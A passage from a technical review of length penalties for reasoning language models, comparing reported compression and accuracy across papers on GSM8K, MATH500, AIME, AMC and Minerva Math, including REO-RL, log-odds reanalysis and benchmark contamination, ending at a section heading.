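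Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate a best length for each problem. They take the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the lengths of all rollouts, and the same two figures, μ₂ and σ₂, for the correct ones. If both sets of lengths follow a normal distribution and the correct ones vary less, the model is most likely to be right at

target = (σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Suppose all rollouts average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the correct ones average 7,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. The target is 6,200 tokens, and correct rollouts longer than that lose reward. If the correct ones average 9,000 instead, the target rises to 9,800 and most of them lose no reward. Hu and colleagues concede that assuming a normal distribution is highly idealised.

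They also scale the penalty so that the longest correct rollout has an advantage of zero. The scaling factor is proportional to the share of wrong rollouts, so there is no length penalty on problems the model always solves, whereas Arora and Zanette's penalty acts most directly on those problems.

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, keep a mild length penalty and change how much each problem counts. A wrong answer earns −1, and a correct one earns about 1, a little more if it is short for its group and a little less if it is long. They then multiply every positive advantage by

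weight = 0.4 + 1.1 / (1 + e^(10(p − 0.75)))

where p is the share of correct rollouts. A success on a problem that the model solves once in eight tries gets a weight of 1.50, and one on a problem it always solves gets 0.48. For negative advantages they put 1 − p in place of p. When every rollout is correct, the longer ones have negative advantages, so their weight is 1.50. The formula therefore discourages long answers most strongly on easy problems and amplifies rare successes on hard ones.

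Zhang and Zuo found that reinforcement learning helped their 7B model mostly on fairly straightforward problems. It did not produce substantial gains on complex ones, and the distilled 14B model without this training still beat the trained 7B model. Hu and colleagues report more positive results, with compression of up to 52.6% alongside higher accuracy, and a relative gain of up to 16.6% on AIME 2025. For the 1.5B distilled model, which they measured at 24.2%, a gain of that size would be about 4 points.

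### The reported figures

The table gives results for the remaining methods, with the change in tokens in brackets. The samples column lists how many answers the researchers drew per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME, in that order. An "original" baseline is the model before the method's training, and a "matched" baseline received the same reinforcement learning without the length penalty. DeepScaleR is DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the 1.5B distilled model that another team trained further with reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B is a larger reasoning model from Alibaba. AIME is the 2024 exam, except in the two rows for Cheng and colleagues, who used the 2025 exam.

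| Source and model | Baseline | Samples | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | MATH500: accuracy | AIME: tokens | AIME: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1, 7B | original | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1,626 → 813 (−50%) | 92.6 → 91.7 | 4,044 → 2,824 (−30%) | 93.3 → 92.1 | 13,173 → 10,893 (−17%) | 55.7 → 51.3 |
| Hou and colleagues, three stages, 1.5B | original | – / 16 / 64 | – | – | 5,560 → 1,938 (−65%) | 82.9 → 83.2 | 15,484 → 5,631 (−64%) | 29.4 → 27.1 |
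| Hou and colleagues, three stages, DeepScaleR | original | – / 16 / 64 | – | – | 3,084 → 1,881 (−39%) | 88.5 → 86.9 | 9,463 → 5,301 (−44%) | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| Hou and colleagues, three stages, QwQ-32B | original | – / 16 / 16 | – | – | 4,289 → 2,162 (−50%) | 95.1 → 93.8 | 13,822 → 7,631 (−45%) | 78.8 → 72.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B | original | 4 / 4 / 32 | 2,066 → 661 (−68%) | 83.7 → 79.1 | 6,449 → 2,978 (−54%) | 79.2 → 81.1 | 14,615 → 8,171 (−44%) | 29.4 → 26.6 |
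| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B | matched | 4 / 4 / 32 | 1,381 → 661 (−52%) | 84.4 → 79.1 | 4,939 → 2,978 (−40%) | 82.2 → 81.1 | 10,701 → 8,171 (−24%) | 31.2 → 26.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | original | 4 / 4 / 32 | 1,702 → 1,122 (−34%) | 86.6 → 83.6 | 3,765 → 2,681 (−29%) | 88.1 → 84.2 | 8,826 → 5,813 (−34%) | 37.9 → 31.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | matched | 4 / 4 / 32 | 1,509 → 1,122 (−26%) | 86.8 → 83.6 | 3,462 → 2,681 (−23%) | 88.0 → 84.2 | 8,094 → 5,813 (−28%) | 40.1 → 31.2 |
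| Cheng and colleagues, 7B | original | 8 / 8 / 64 | 1,842 → 450 (−76%) | 91.6 → 88.1 | 3,832 → 1,568 (−59%) | 92.6 → 90.4 | 11,007 → 7,150 (−35%) | 37.7 → 36.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 1.5B | original | 8 / 8 / 64 | 2,294 → 841 (−63%) | 83.4 → 82.7 | 4,869 → 2,233 (−54%) | 83.7 → 82.5 | 12,129 → 6,434 (−47%) | 22.8 → 21.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Laser-D, 1.5B | original | – / 4 / 16 | – | – | 5,042 → 1,872 (−63%) | 83.9 → 84.2 | 15,956 → 5,750 (−64%) | 28.9 → 34.2 |
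| Liu and colleagues, Laser-D, 7B | original | – / 4 / 16 | – | – | 4,017 → 1,836 (−54%) | 92.6 → 92.2 | 13,414 → 5,379 (−60%) | 53.1 → 58.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Laser-DE, 32B | original | – / 4 / 16 | – | – | 3,553 → 2,314 (−35%) | 94.4 → 93.2 | 10,335 → 6,785 (−34%) | 71.7 → 70.8 |
| Ling and colleagues, α = 5, 1.5B | original | 1 / 3 / 10 | 720 → 411 (−43%) | 76.5 → 86.3 | 5,446 → 3,350 (−38%) | 82.9 → 81.9 | 15,643 → 13,327 (−15%) | 27.7 → 33.7 |
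| Ling and colleagues, α = 4, 7B | original | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1,629 → 218 (−87%) | 92.6 → 90.1 | 4,141 → 1,906 (−54%) | 92.4 → 91.3 | 12,816 → 9,056 (−29%) | 54.7 → 55.7 |

Two of the papers report better results than any one of their models achieved. In their introduction, Arora and Zanette describe a 7B model with about 50% compression on GSM8K at similar accuracy, 30% on MATH500 with a 1-point loss, and 16% on AIME 2024 with a slight gain. In their detailed results, the model trained at α = 0.1 matched the GSM8K and MATH500 figures but lost 4.4 points on AIME at 17% compression. The slight AIME gain came from the model trained at α = 0.05, which gained 0.3 points at 18% compression but achieved only 19% compression on MATH500.

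Ling and colleagues' main results for their 1.5B model combine GSM8K and AIME scores from α = 5 with a MATH500 score from α = 2. They therefore show a gain of 2.2 points on MATH500, although the α = 5 model lost 1 point.

AIME results also vary erratically between settings. Arora and Zanette's 7B model scored 53.7, 56.0, 51.3, 53.3 and 51.3% at α = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The α = 0.4 model even produced longer AIME outputs than the α = 0.2 model. When Huang and colleagues trained on 500 problems instead of 2,000, AIME outputs were 27% shorter than the original model's and accuracy rose 0.5 points. With 1,000 problems, outputs were 29% shorter and accuracy fell 4.4 points. The extra two percentage points of compression are unlikely to explain this difference in accuracy.

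On GSM8K, the untrained 1.5B model averaged 676 tokens in Arora and Zanette's tests, 720 in Ling and colleagues', 2,066 in Huang and colleagues' and 2,294 in Cheng and colleagues'. Differences in prompt format may explain the variation. Even after 63% compression, Cheng and colleagues' penalised 1.5B model averaged more tokens on GSM8K than the untrained model did in Arora and Zanette's tests. GSM8K compression figures from different papers therefore can't be compared.

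The 9.8-point gain on GSM8K in Ling and colleagues' 1.5B row probably has little to do with the penalty. Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model gained 9.5 points on GSM8K from reinforcement learning without a penalty, while its outputs grew from 676 tokens to 1,283. With a penalty of α = 0.1, the outputs were about as long as the original model's, and the score was 6.9 points above the original's but 2.6 below the unpenalised version's. The same comparison with an unpenalised version, using Huang and colleagues' matched rows, changes a 1.9-point gain on MATH500 to a 1.1-point loss and increases the AIME loss from 2.8 points to 4.6.

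### Larger losses on easy benchmarks

With LC-R1, the 7B model lost more accuracy on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. It lost 3.5 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH500, 1.5 on AIME 2025 and 1.0 on OlympiadBench. The 1.5B model showed the usual pattern of larger losses on harder benchmarks, losing 0.7 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on MATH500 and 1.6 on AIME 2025.

Whether the 7B result reverses the pattern depends on the measure. In the relative terms Cheng and colleagues use to summarise their results, accuracy fell 3.8% on GSM8K and 4.0% on AIME. The error rate, however, rose by about two fifths on GSM8K, from 8.4% to 11.9%, and barely changed on AIME.

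Strong penalties can also reduce accuracy most on the easy benchmarks. At α = 0.4, Arora and Zanette's 7B model lost 10.3 points on GSM8K, 10.0 on MATH500 and 4.4 on AIME. Its outputs shrank by 93% on GSM8K, to an average of 106 tokens, but by only 25% on AIME. Ling and colleagues' 7B model in the table lost 2.5 points on GSM8K, where its outputs were 87% shorter, and gained 1 point on AIME, where they were 29% shorter. For both models, the change in accuracy was worse on GSM8K, where outputs were shortened more, than on AIME.

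That explanation doesn't cover the runs in which Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with Arora and Zanette's reward. At α = 0.05, accuracy fell by 9.5 points on MATH500 with 76% compression, but rose by 1.3 points on AIME with 70% compression. A likely cause is the division by the standard deviation described above, which cancels α on problems where every rollout is correct. Mean length on MATH500 stayed between 1,069 and 1,228 tokens at all four penalty strengths, from 0.05 to 0.4, as expected if α had no effect there. Few groups on AIME are all correct, so the unchecked pressure to shorten responses would mostly not arise there.

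O1-Pruner, an earlier method that rewards answers for being shorter than the original model's, looks like another exception, but two tests of it gave different results. When Huang and colleagues tested it on the 1.5B model, accuracy fell 6.7 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on MATH500 but rose 3.0 on AIME 2024. Cheng and colleagues trained their own version from the same starting model, and accuracy fell 0.7 points on GSM8K and rose slightly on MATH500 and AIME 2025. The two MATH500 results differ by 8 points, which is larger than most of the effects in the table.

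Liu and colleagues' series of plain training budgets is more informative because only the budget changes. The table shows how many points the 1.5B model's accuracy changed relative to the original model.

| Training budget | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | −1.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| 8,192 | −2.1 | −0.7 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| 7,168 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −5.6 |
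| 6,144 | −3.0 | −5.4 | −1.2 | −8.7 |
| 4,096 | −6.2 | −9.4 | −4.8 | −9.7 |
| 2,048 | −10.7 | −14.7 | −7.4 | −13.1 |

As the token budget shrinks, accuracy falls first on AIME, and at the middle budgets it falls by far the most there. Liu and colleagues stress AIME's drop at 4,096 tokens as much the largest of all, but the drop on AMC 2023 was almost as large at that budget and larger at 2,048. AIME accuracy may have had less room to fall, since the model started at only 28.9% and had already lost nearly half of that.

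This model lost less accuracy on OlympiadBench than on MATH500 at every budget, even though OlympiadBench is much harder for it and its outputs there shrank by more. Harder benchmarks therefore don't always lose more accuracy, even within one experiment. The model's successes on OlympiadBench may come mainly from problems that are easy for it, while it fails the others at any length.

### How much shorter the outputs get

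In every comparison that starts from a distilled model and includes GSM8K, compression is highest on GSM8K, lower on MATH500 and lowest on AIME. Arora and Zanette's 7B model is typical, with compression of 50% on GSM8K, 30% on MATH500 and 17% on AIME.

Answers to easy problems contain more text that can be removed. One example from Hou and colleagues is to find the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. Under a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original model used 453 tokens on understanding the problem and answered 40 miles, which assumes that she starts on day 1 and walks ten times. It then used 991 tokens to confirm this wrong answer before reaching the limit. The penalised model used 166 tokens on understanding the problem, accounted for a later start that leaves only nine walks, and answered 36 miles after about 1,400 tokens in total.

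After Ling and colleagues' training, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning stage entirely. It wrote a separate thinking section for only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME. The training included no AIME problems, so the model must have been responding to something in the questions themselves.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning comes before its first correct answer. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the share was 74% on AIME 2025 and 47% on MATH500, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was 67% and 60%. Some of the gap between the benchmarks may come from how the share was measured. LC-R1's training rule counts reasoning that never reaches the correct answer as needed in full, and if the measurement does the same, the many failures on AIME raise its share. Still, if small models are similar, a cut of a quarter to a third on AIME could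 come entirely from repeated checking, while a 60% cut would have to shorten the working that leads to the answer.

The differences are smaller within a benchmark than between benchmarks. MATH labels its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest). On MATH500, Huang and colleagues' 1.5B model compressed its outputs by 61% at level 1, 64% at level 2, and at least 50% at levels 3 to 5. Accuracy held roughly steady at levels 1 and 2 and rose slightly at levels 3 to 5. These changes are relative to the original model, though, and extra reinforcement learning alone raised the MATH500 score by 3 points. Cheng and colleagues plotted each AIME 2025 problem and found about the same compression on problems the model usually solves as on those it usually fails.

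The exceptions are the results from Hou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, where outputs were compressed about as much on AIME as on MATH500, or more. This is expected with a plain budget, because AIME outputs exceed it most. It is unexpected with Laser-D, which keeps a target near 16,384 tokens for hard problems, yet the 1.5B model's AIME outputs fell by 64%, to 5,750 tokens. The model had probably learned to be brief on easier problems. Allowing long answers on hard problems seems to preserve accuracy more than length.

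### Losses where compression is similar

The fairest comparisons are those in which reasoning was shortened by similar amounts on the hard and easy benchmarks. Hou and colleagues' two models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning come closest to this. DeepScaleR, with compression between 39 and 44% on all four benchmarks, lost 1.6 points on MATH500, 1.8 on AMC 2023, 2.6 on OlympiadBench and 3.8 on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B, with compression between 45 and 54%, lost 1.3 points on MATH500, 1.6 on AMC 2023, 3.8 on OlympiadBench and 6.3 on AIME 2024. Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR model also allows this comparison. Against the matched baseline, it lost 3.2 points on GSM8K with 26% compression, 3.8 on MATH500 with 23% and 9 on AIME with 28%.

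The distilled models' results look much better. With more than 60% compression throughout, Hou and colleagues' 1.5B model lost 2.3 points on AIME but gained 1.5 on OlympiadBench and 2.9 on AMC 2023. Laser-D gained about 5 points on AIME at both sizes. Hou and colleagues call the distilled models "unsaturated" because they learned by imitation alone and can still improve easily through reinforcement learning. Such improvement can hide accuracy lost to shorter reasoning. Laser-D has no matched baseline, so this effect may explain some or all of its 5-point gain. Results from the 32B distilled model support that reading. It already solved over 76% of the training problems, so it had less to gain, and with 34 to 40% compression it lost 1.2 points on MATH500, 0.9 on AIME and 2.4 on OlympiadBench.

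Hou and colleagues' AIME losses also partly reflect how they chose which version of each model to keep. They tested the versions on AIME 2022 and 2023 and, among those that lost no more than a tenth of the model's original accuracy, kept the one with the shortest outputs. On AIME 2024, the three models in the table lost 8 to 9% of their original accuracy, just within that limit. A stricter limit might have given smaller losses and longer outputs.

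Accuracy loss rises most steeply with problem difficulty for a method that does not use reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette sampled eight answers to each training problem and fine-tuned the 7B model to imitate the shortest correct one. The model lost 4.7 points of accuracy on GSM8K with 73% compression, 15.1 on MATH500 with 65%, and 35.7 on AIME with 57%. Imitation gives the model no feedback on whether its new short answers are right, which may be why accuracy fell so much on hard problems.

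Most of the small AIME losses in the table occurred at much lower compression than the same models reached on easier problems, and a small loss at light compression does not reliably predict the loss at heavier compression. Ling and colleagues' 7B model gained 1 point on AIME at α = 4, with 29% compression. At α = 10, compression on AIME was 43% and accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by about as much, 13.5 points, but only after outputs had shrunk by 80%.

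## Accuracy loss at equal compression in one controlled comparison

The results above come from teams that chose different starting models, training problems and penalty strengths. Gao and colleagues instead applied more than a dozen methods to the same models, using the same code and tests. Several of their penalised models also shortened outputs by nearly the same percentage on every benchmark, so their results show how much accuracy drops on hard problems when outputs shrink no more than on easier ones.

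The comparison covered four models: the 1.5B and 7B distilled models, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The 135,000 training problems came from two public collections. The 1.5B model trained on both collections and the other three on one, so every method tried on a given model used the same problems. Some methods trained with a budget of between 512 and 32,000 tokens. Others used Arora and Zanette's reward, the O1-Pruner reward, imitation of the shortest correct answers, or preference learning, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs to favour one over the other. In testing, every model answered each problem 32 times, with a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

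The starting scores are reproducible. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also drew 32 answers per problem from the original 7B distilled model and Qwen3-8B. Their eight scores on the same four benchmarks are all within 2.2 points of Gao and colleagues'.

However, the comparison includes neither GSM8K nor MATH500, so its easiest benchmark is AMC 2023. Each training run used a single random seed. The models with a training budget also had a longer training history than the others. Gao and colleagues started them with a budget of 16,000 tokens, trained until progress stopped, then halved the budget and continued, so a model with a 4,000-token budget had already been through two stages.

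### The efficiency frontier and the gap below it

Gao and colleagues' frontier is the best accuracy any fine-tuned version of a model reached at each token limit. For the 7B model, averaged over the four benchmarks, it rises from 38.6% at 1,024 tokens to 53.8% at 4,096, 64.1% at 16,384 and 65.3% at 32,768. Qwen3-8B's frontier is higher than the 7B model's at 32,768 tokens (72.9%) but slightly lower at 4,096.

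The Reasoning Efficiency Gap (REG) measures how far a model falls below this frontier. It adds up the shortfall at every limit L:

REG = Σ (frontier accuracy at L − model's accuracy at L), for L from 1 to 16,384

In practice they measure accuracy at 32 limits and interpolate. The 7B model trained without a penalty has a REG of 1,425. Dividing by 16,384 gives 0.087, so the model's accuracy is on average 8.7 percentage points below the frontier.

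A low REG doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a shortfall at 500 tokens counts as much as one at 16,000. The 7B model trained with a 4,000-token budget had a REG on AIME 2024 within 1% of the unpenalised model's, although its accuracy was 17.9 points lower. It did better at low token limits and worse at high ones, and these differences nearly cancelled out. Accuracy and length are therefore more useful here than REG.

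### How REO-RL rewards an early answer

Gao and colleagues designed their own method, REO-RL, to reduce REG directly. The model first writes a complete rollout. The program then cuts the reasoning at five budgets, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and at each cut adds a line in which the model appears to have suddenly found the answer. This forces it to give a final answer with almost no further working. Each correct answer earns a weight, and so does a correct answer at full length:

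weight of budget i = (next budget − previous budget) / 2

These are the weights of the trapezium rule, a standard way to estimate an area from a few heights, so the total approximates the sum of rewards over every possible limit. Each stretch of tokens gets credit only for the answers from that point on.

For example, with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and a maximum of 32,000, the weights are 1,000, 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, plus 8,000 for the full output. A rollout earns 29,000 if the model can give the right answer from 3,000 tokens onward, 20,000 if it needs 12,000 tokens, and 8,000 if it needs 20,000. A plain 4,000-token budget would give the first rollout a reward of 1 and the other two 0. REO-RL therefore rewards early correct answers more than late ones, but still rewards a late correct answer more than a wrong one.

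When Gao and colleagues weighted all budgets equally, which gives small budgets more influence than the usual weighting does, the 7B model wrote 6% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 1.4 points lower.

### The 7B model

The baseline for the 7B results is the model after reinforcement learning without a penalty. It scored 66.2% on AIME 2024 (14,265 tokens), 52.9% on AIME 2025 (16,305 tokens), 93.9% on AMC 2023 (7,260 tokens) and 44.6% on Minerva Math (7,301 tokens). The penalised models started from a checkpoint that had already been trained this way.

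Each cell gives compression, then the change in accuracy in points, both relative to that baseline. MRT rewards each reasoning step for progress towards the right answer.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 26%, −2.1 | 30%, −2.1 | 34%, +0.5 | 41%, +0.6 |
| MRT | 35%, −0.1 | 35%, −2.4 | 31%, −0.2 | 34%, +0.1 |
| O1-Pruner reward | 36%, −0.7 | 36%, −1.8 | 41%, +0.5 | 50%, −0.2 |
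| REO-RL | 46%, −2.3 | 49%, −4.2 | 43%, −0.5 | 49%, +0.9 |
| 4,000-token budget | 76%, −17.9 | 79%, −17.5 | 71%, −4.8 | 76%, −1.1 |
| 2,000-token budget | 86%, −29.8 | 89%, −25.3 | 80%, −9.6 | 83%, −0.7 |
| 1,000-token budget | 91%, −39.6 | 93%, −33.2 | 87%, −20.9 | 91%, −3.9 |

With the 4,000-token budget, outputs shrank by 71 to 79% on all four benchmarks, but accuracy fell by nearly four times as many points on the two AIME exams as on AMC, and by about sixteen times as many as on Minerva Math. Unequal compression can't explain differences that large. Part of the loss on AIME is accuracy that reinforcement learning had just added. Compared with the original distilled model, the penalised model's accuracy was 7.0 points lower on AIME 2024, 4.3 lower on AIME 2025 and 1.8 lower on AMC.

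Accuracy loss rises steeply with compression. The O1-Pruner reward removed 36% of the tokens on both AIME exams and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while REO-RL removed almost half and lowered it by 2 to 4 points. The 4,000-token budget removed about three quarters and lowered accuracy by about 18 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that light cuts mostly remove repeated checking, though the methods also differ in ways other than how much they cut.

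Accuracy loss also depends on the method, even when outputs are about the same length. In one version of preference learning, Gao and colleagues favored short correct answers over much longer correct ones. They also favored long wrong answers over short wrong ones so that the model would keep trying when it failed. This model's AIME outputs were about as short as REO-RL's, with compression of 47% and 51%, but its accuracy fell by 6.1 and 6.7 points.

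Gao and colleagues also selected 71 test questions that seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, each answered correctly more than half the time. On these, the unpenalised 7B model and the REO-RL one both scored 93.5%, but REO-RL's correct answers were 41% shorter, averaging 4,524 tokens instead of 7,732. The equal accuracy suggests that the points REO-RL lost on AIME came from questions outside this set.

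### Why Minerva Math lost so little

Neither initial accuracy nor response length reliably predicted how much accuracy the 7B model lost on a benchmark. Minerva Math was the hardest of the four by accuracy, with the model solving fewer than half of its problems, but it had the smallest loss at every budget. Before the penalty, the model wrote about 7,300 tokens on both Minerva Math and AMC, but with the 4,000-token budget it lost 1.1 points on Minerva Math and 4.8 on AMC.

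Longer reasoning probably wouldn't fix the distilled 7B model's errors on Minerva Math. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the model scored 53.2% on AIME 2024 and 43.1% on Minerva Math. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far stronger model, scored 90.0% on AIME 2024 but only 48.4% on Minerva Math, where no model in their table reached 50%. Missing knowledge or strict grading could keep scores this low, and neither depends much on how long the model reasons.

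Tu and colleagues found that switching off Qwen3-8B's long reasoning cut its median output on Minerva Math from 7,105 tokens to 662 and its score from 49.1% to 39.8%. On AIME 2024, the median fell by only 43%, but the score dropped from 77.3% to 25.4%. These results also suggest that the accuracy loss depends on how many of the model's correct answers need long outputs, not on how low its score was to begin with.

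### The same losses in log-odds

AMC and AIME also differ in baseline accuracy. The unpenalised model answers 93.9% of AMC attempts correctly, so it has little room to improve and most of its correct answers are probably secure. A 5-point loss from that level may reflect as large a change in the model as a 15-point loss from about 50%. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) where p is the accuracy, account for this.

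For AMC under the 4,000-token budget, the calculation is

before: ln(0.939 / 0.061) = ln 15.39 = 2.73
after: ln(0.891 / 0.109) = ln 8.17 = 2.10
loss: 0.63

For AIME 2024 it is

before: ln(0.662 / 0.338) = ln 1.96 = 0.67
after: ln(0.483 / 0.517) = ln 0.93 = −0.07
loss: 0.74

The odds of a correct answer fell by similar amounts, 47% on AMC and 52% on AIME 2024. If AMC had started at 66.2% accuracy and lost the same 0.63 in log-odds, it would have ended at 51.0%, a drop of 15.2 points instead of 4.8. On this measure, AMC's starting accuracy accounts for about 10 of the 13 points between the two benchmarks' drops.

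| Log-odds lost by the 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-token budget | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 2,000-token budget | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,000-token budget | 1.68 | 1.52 | 1.74 | 0.16 |

With the 1,000-token budget, AMC lost slightly more than either AIME exam, even though its outputs shrank less. Minerva Math lost much less than all three, even if we assume that half of its problems are out of reach for any model and the real maximum is therefore 50%. Under that assumption, its fall from 44.6% to 43.5% is a fall from 89% to 87% of the maximum. That is a loss of 0.21 in log-odds, a third of the loss on AMC.

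Taking the log-odds of an average score treats all the problems in a benchmark as if they were alike. AMC's loss amounts to about two problems out of 40. The penalty may have made the model slightly less likely to solve every AMC problem, or it may have left most of them unaffected and caused failures on a few that resemble AIME problems. The second possibility would fit the usual explanation, that only problems needing long working suffer, but average scores can't show which one occurred. Points still matter to someone deciding whether to use a penalised model, since 18 extra wrong answers in 100 are worse than 5. But a larger drop in points on AIME than on AMC isn't enough to show that the penalty does more damage to reasoning on harder problems.

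### Qwen3 and the two AIME exams

For Qwen3, Gao and colleagues trained the released models directly and did not run unpenalised reinforcement learning, so the baseline is the original model. Qwen3-8B with the 8,000-token budget had the most even compression in the study, between 51 and 53% on all four benchmarks.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
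| REO-RL | 39%, −1.5 | 36%, −8.2 | 48%, +0.3 | 50%, −0.5 |
| 8,000-token budget | 52%, −3.4 | 53%, −15.8 | 51%, −2.7 | 51%, 0.0 |
| 4,000-token budget | 55%, −12.8 | 61%, −21.9 | 53%, −5.8 | 53%, −0.2 |
| 2,000-token budget | 66%, −22.9 | 73%, −32.1 | 58%, −9.9 | 58%, −0.9 |
| 1,000-token budget | 66%, −42.8 | 70%, −44.5 | 77%, −27.2 | 81%, −8.8 |

Accuracy on Minerva Math again barely fell until the tightest budget. With the 8,000-token budget, accuracy fell by very different amounts on the two AIME exams. The gap remains when the losses are measured in log-odds, at 0.17 and 0.66 for the two AIME exams and 0.45 for AMC. Some of the difference could be chance.

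Mean length is also a poor measure of how these budgets affected the model. When the budget dropped from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's average output on AIME 2024 stayed at about 5,200 tokens, but its accuracy fell by another 20 points. Both averages are well above the budgets, so the model had not learned to finish within them. The distilled 7B model with a 1,000-token budget averaged 1,242 tokens on the same exam.

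Qwen3-4B went further in this direction, producing longer outputs than the original model on every benchmark after training with a 1,000-token budget. Average output length grew from 14,809 to 22,992 tokens on AIME 2024 and from 8,397 to 19,078 on AMC, while accuracy fell by 46.1 and 23.4 points, respectively. Outputs were shortest with the 4,000-token budget and grew longer as the budget shrank below that.

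The model's correct answers were also long, so wrong answers that ran to the limit can't fully explain the average of 19,078 tokens. It got 73.6% of AMC attempts right, and even if every wrong answer had used all 32,768 tokens, the correct ones would still have averaged about 14,000. A possible cause of the length is that training stopped each rollout at the budget, so nothing the model would have written after that point affected its reward. In testing, it had 32 times as much room and may have kept writing after it had the answer. Whatever the cause, a training budget doesn't always shorten outputs, and shorter outputs can't explain the drop in Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

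### Contamination of older benchmarks

AIME 2024 had been online for much longer than AIME 2025 when Alibaba trained Qwen3. If a model's training data contains the exam problems and solutions, which is called contamination, the model might recall some answers with little reasoning. A length penalty would then reduce its accuracy less on the older exam.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found signs of contamination by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results would predict. The discrepancy was much smaller for the less well-known HMMT. AIME 2025 isn't entirely free of contamination either, since they found eight of its problems online in a similar form, but most of these were easy.

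A more direct test is to show a model the first part of a problem and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues devised this test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), and Tu and colleagues repeated it on more models. Qwen3-8B-Base is the version of the model before Alibaba trained it to reason and converse. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word on 33% of AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025. Results with 80% of the text are less informative because AIME problems often end in a stock phrase. A Llama model from Meta completed 17% of the 2024 problems when given 80% of the text, but none when given 60%.

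A model can recall a question without recalling its answer. Given 80% of the text, Qwen3-8B-Base correctly answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (13%) and one AIME 2025 problem. The 12.4-point difference between Qwen3-8B's losses on the two exams also amounts to nearly four problems, so contamination is large enough to be a possible explanation for it.

Three other results make it less likely. The first concerns the finished Qwen3-8B, which is the model Gao and colleagues penalised, not the base version. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave both models 80% of the text of AIME 2024 problems, the base model completed 53% of the problems exactly and the finished model completed 3%. This removes most of the direct evidence of recall, although the finished model may still have memorised the problems, since training it to answer questions could have made it less likely to continue a text.

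The distilled 7B model's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that recall protects accuracy. DeepSeek built the model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which shows some of the clearest signs of contamination. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four AIME 2024 problems correctly with the full text and four with only the first 40%. On AIME 2025 it went from five to none. If recall protected accuracy, the distilled model should have lost less on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. It lost about the same on both with the 4,000-token budget, and more on AIME 2024 with the tighter budgets.

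Finally, a recalled answer needs very few tokens, so recall should help most under the tightest budget. But the difference between Qwen3-8B's losses on the two exams shrank from 12.4 points with the 8,000-token budget to 1.7 points with the 1,000-token budget.

Contamination doesn't explain why accuracy held up on Minerva Math either. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base could complete 53% of AMC 2023 problems from the first 60% of the text, but no Minerva Math problems. Yet accuracy fell more on AMC than on Minerva Math at every training budget. They note that a model that can complete a problem has very likely seen it, but one that can't may have seen a paraphrase. They also ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to check that Qwen models aren't just good at completing text, and found no consistent advantage over Llama.

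Contamination may matter more for MATH500, which Gao and colleagues left out but most other papers use as their easy benchmark. Given only the first 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 41% of MATH500 correctly in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests and 29% in Tu and colleagues'. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that its MATH500 score rose even when they trained it with random rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, it improved steadily only when rewarded for correct answers. They attribute the difference to memorization, though part of the MATH500 gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format.

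If the distilled models inherited some of this recall, they could keep their MATH500 scores with very short outputs partly because they had memorized many of the answers. The contrast between MATH500 and AIME 2025 would then reflect the age of the benchmarks as well as their difficulty. Testing the models on newly written school-level problems would separate the effect of age from that of difficulty.

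## Baselines trained for different lengths of time

Most papers compare a model trained with a length penalty to the distilled model it started from. The measured change in accuracy therefore includes any gain from reinforcement learning, which can hide a loss caused by the penalty. Reinforcement learning often shortens a distilled model's outputs too, in which case part of the compression isn't due to the penalty.

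### Two baselines for the same 1.5B model

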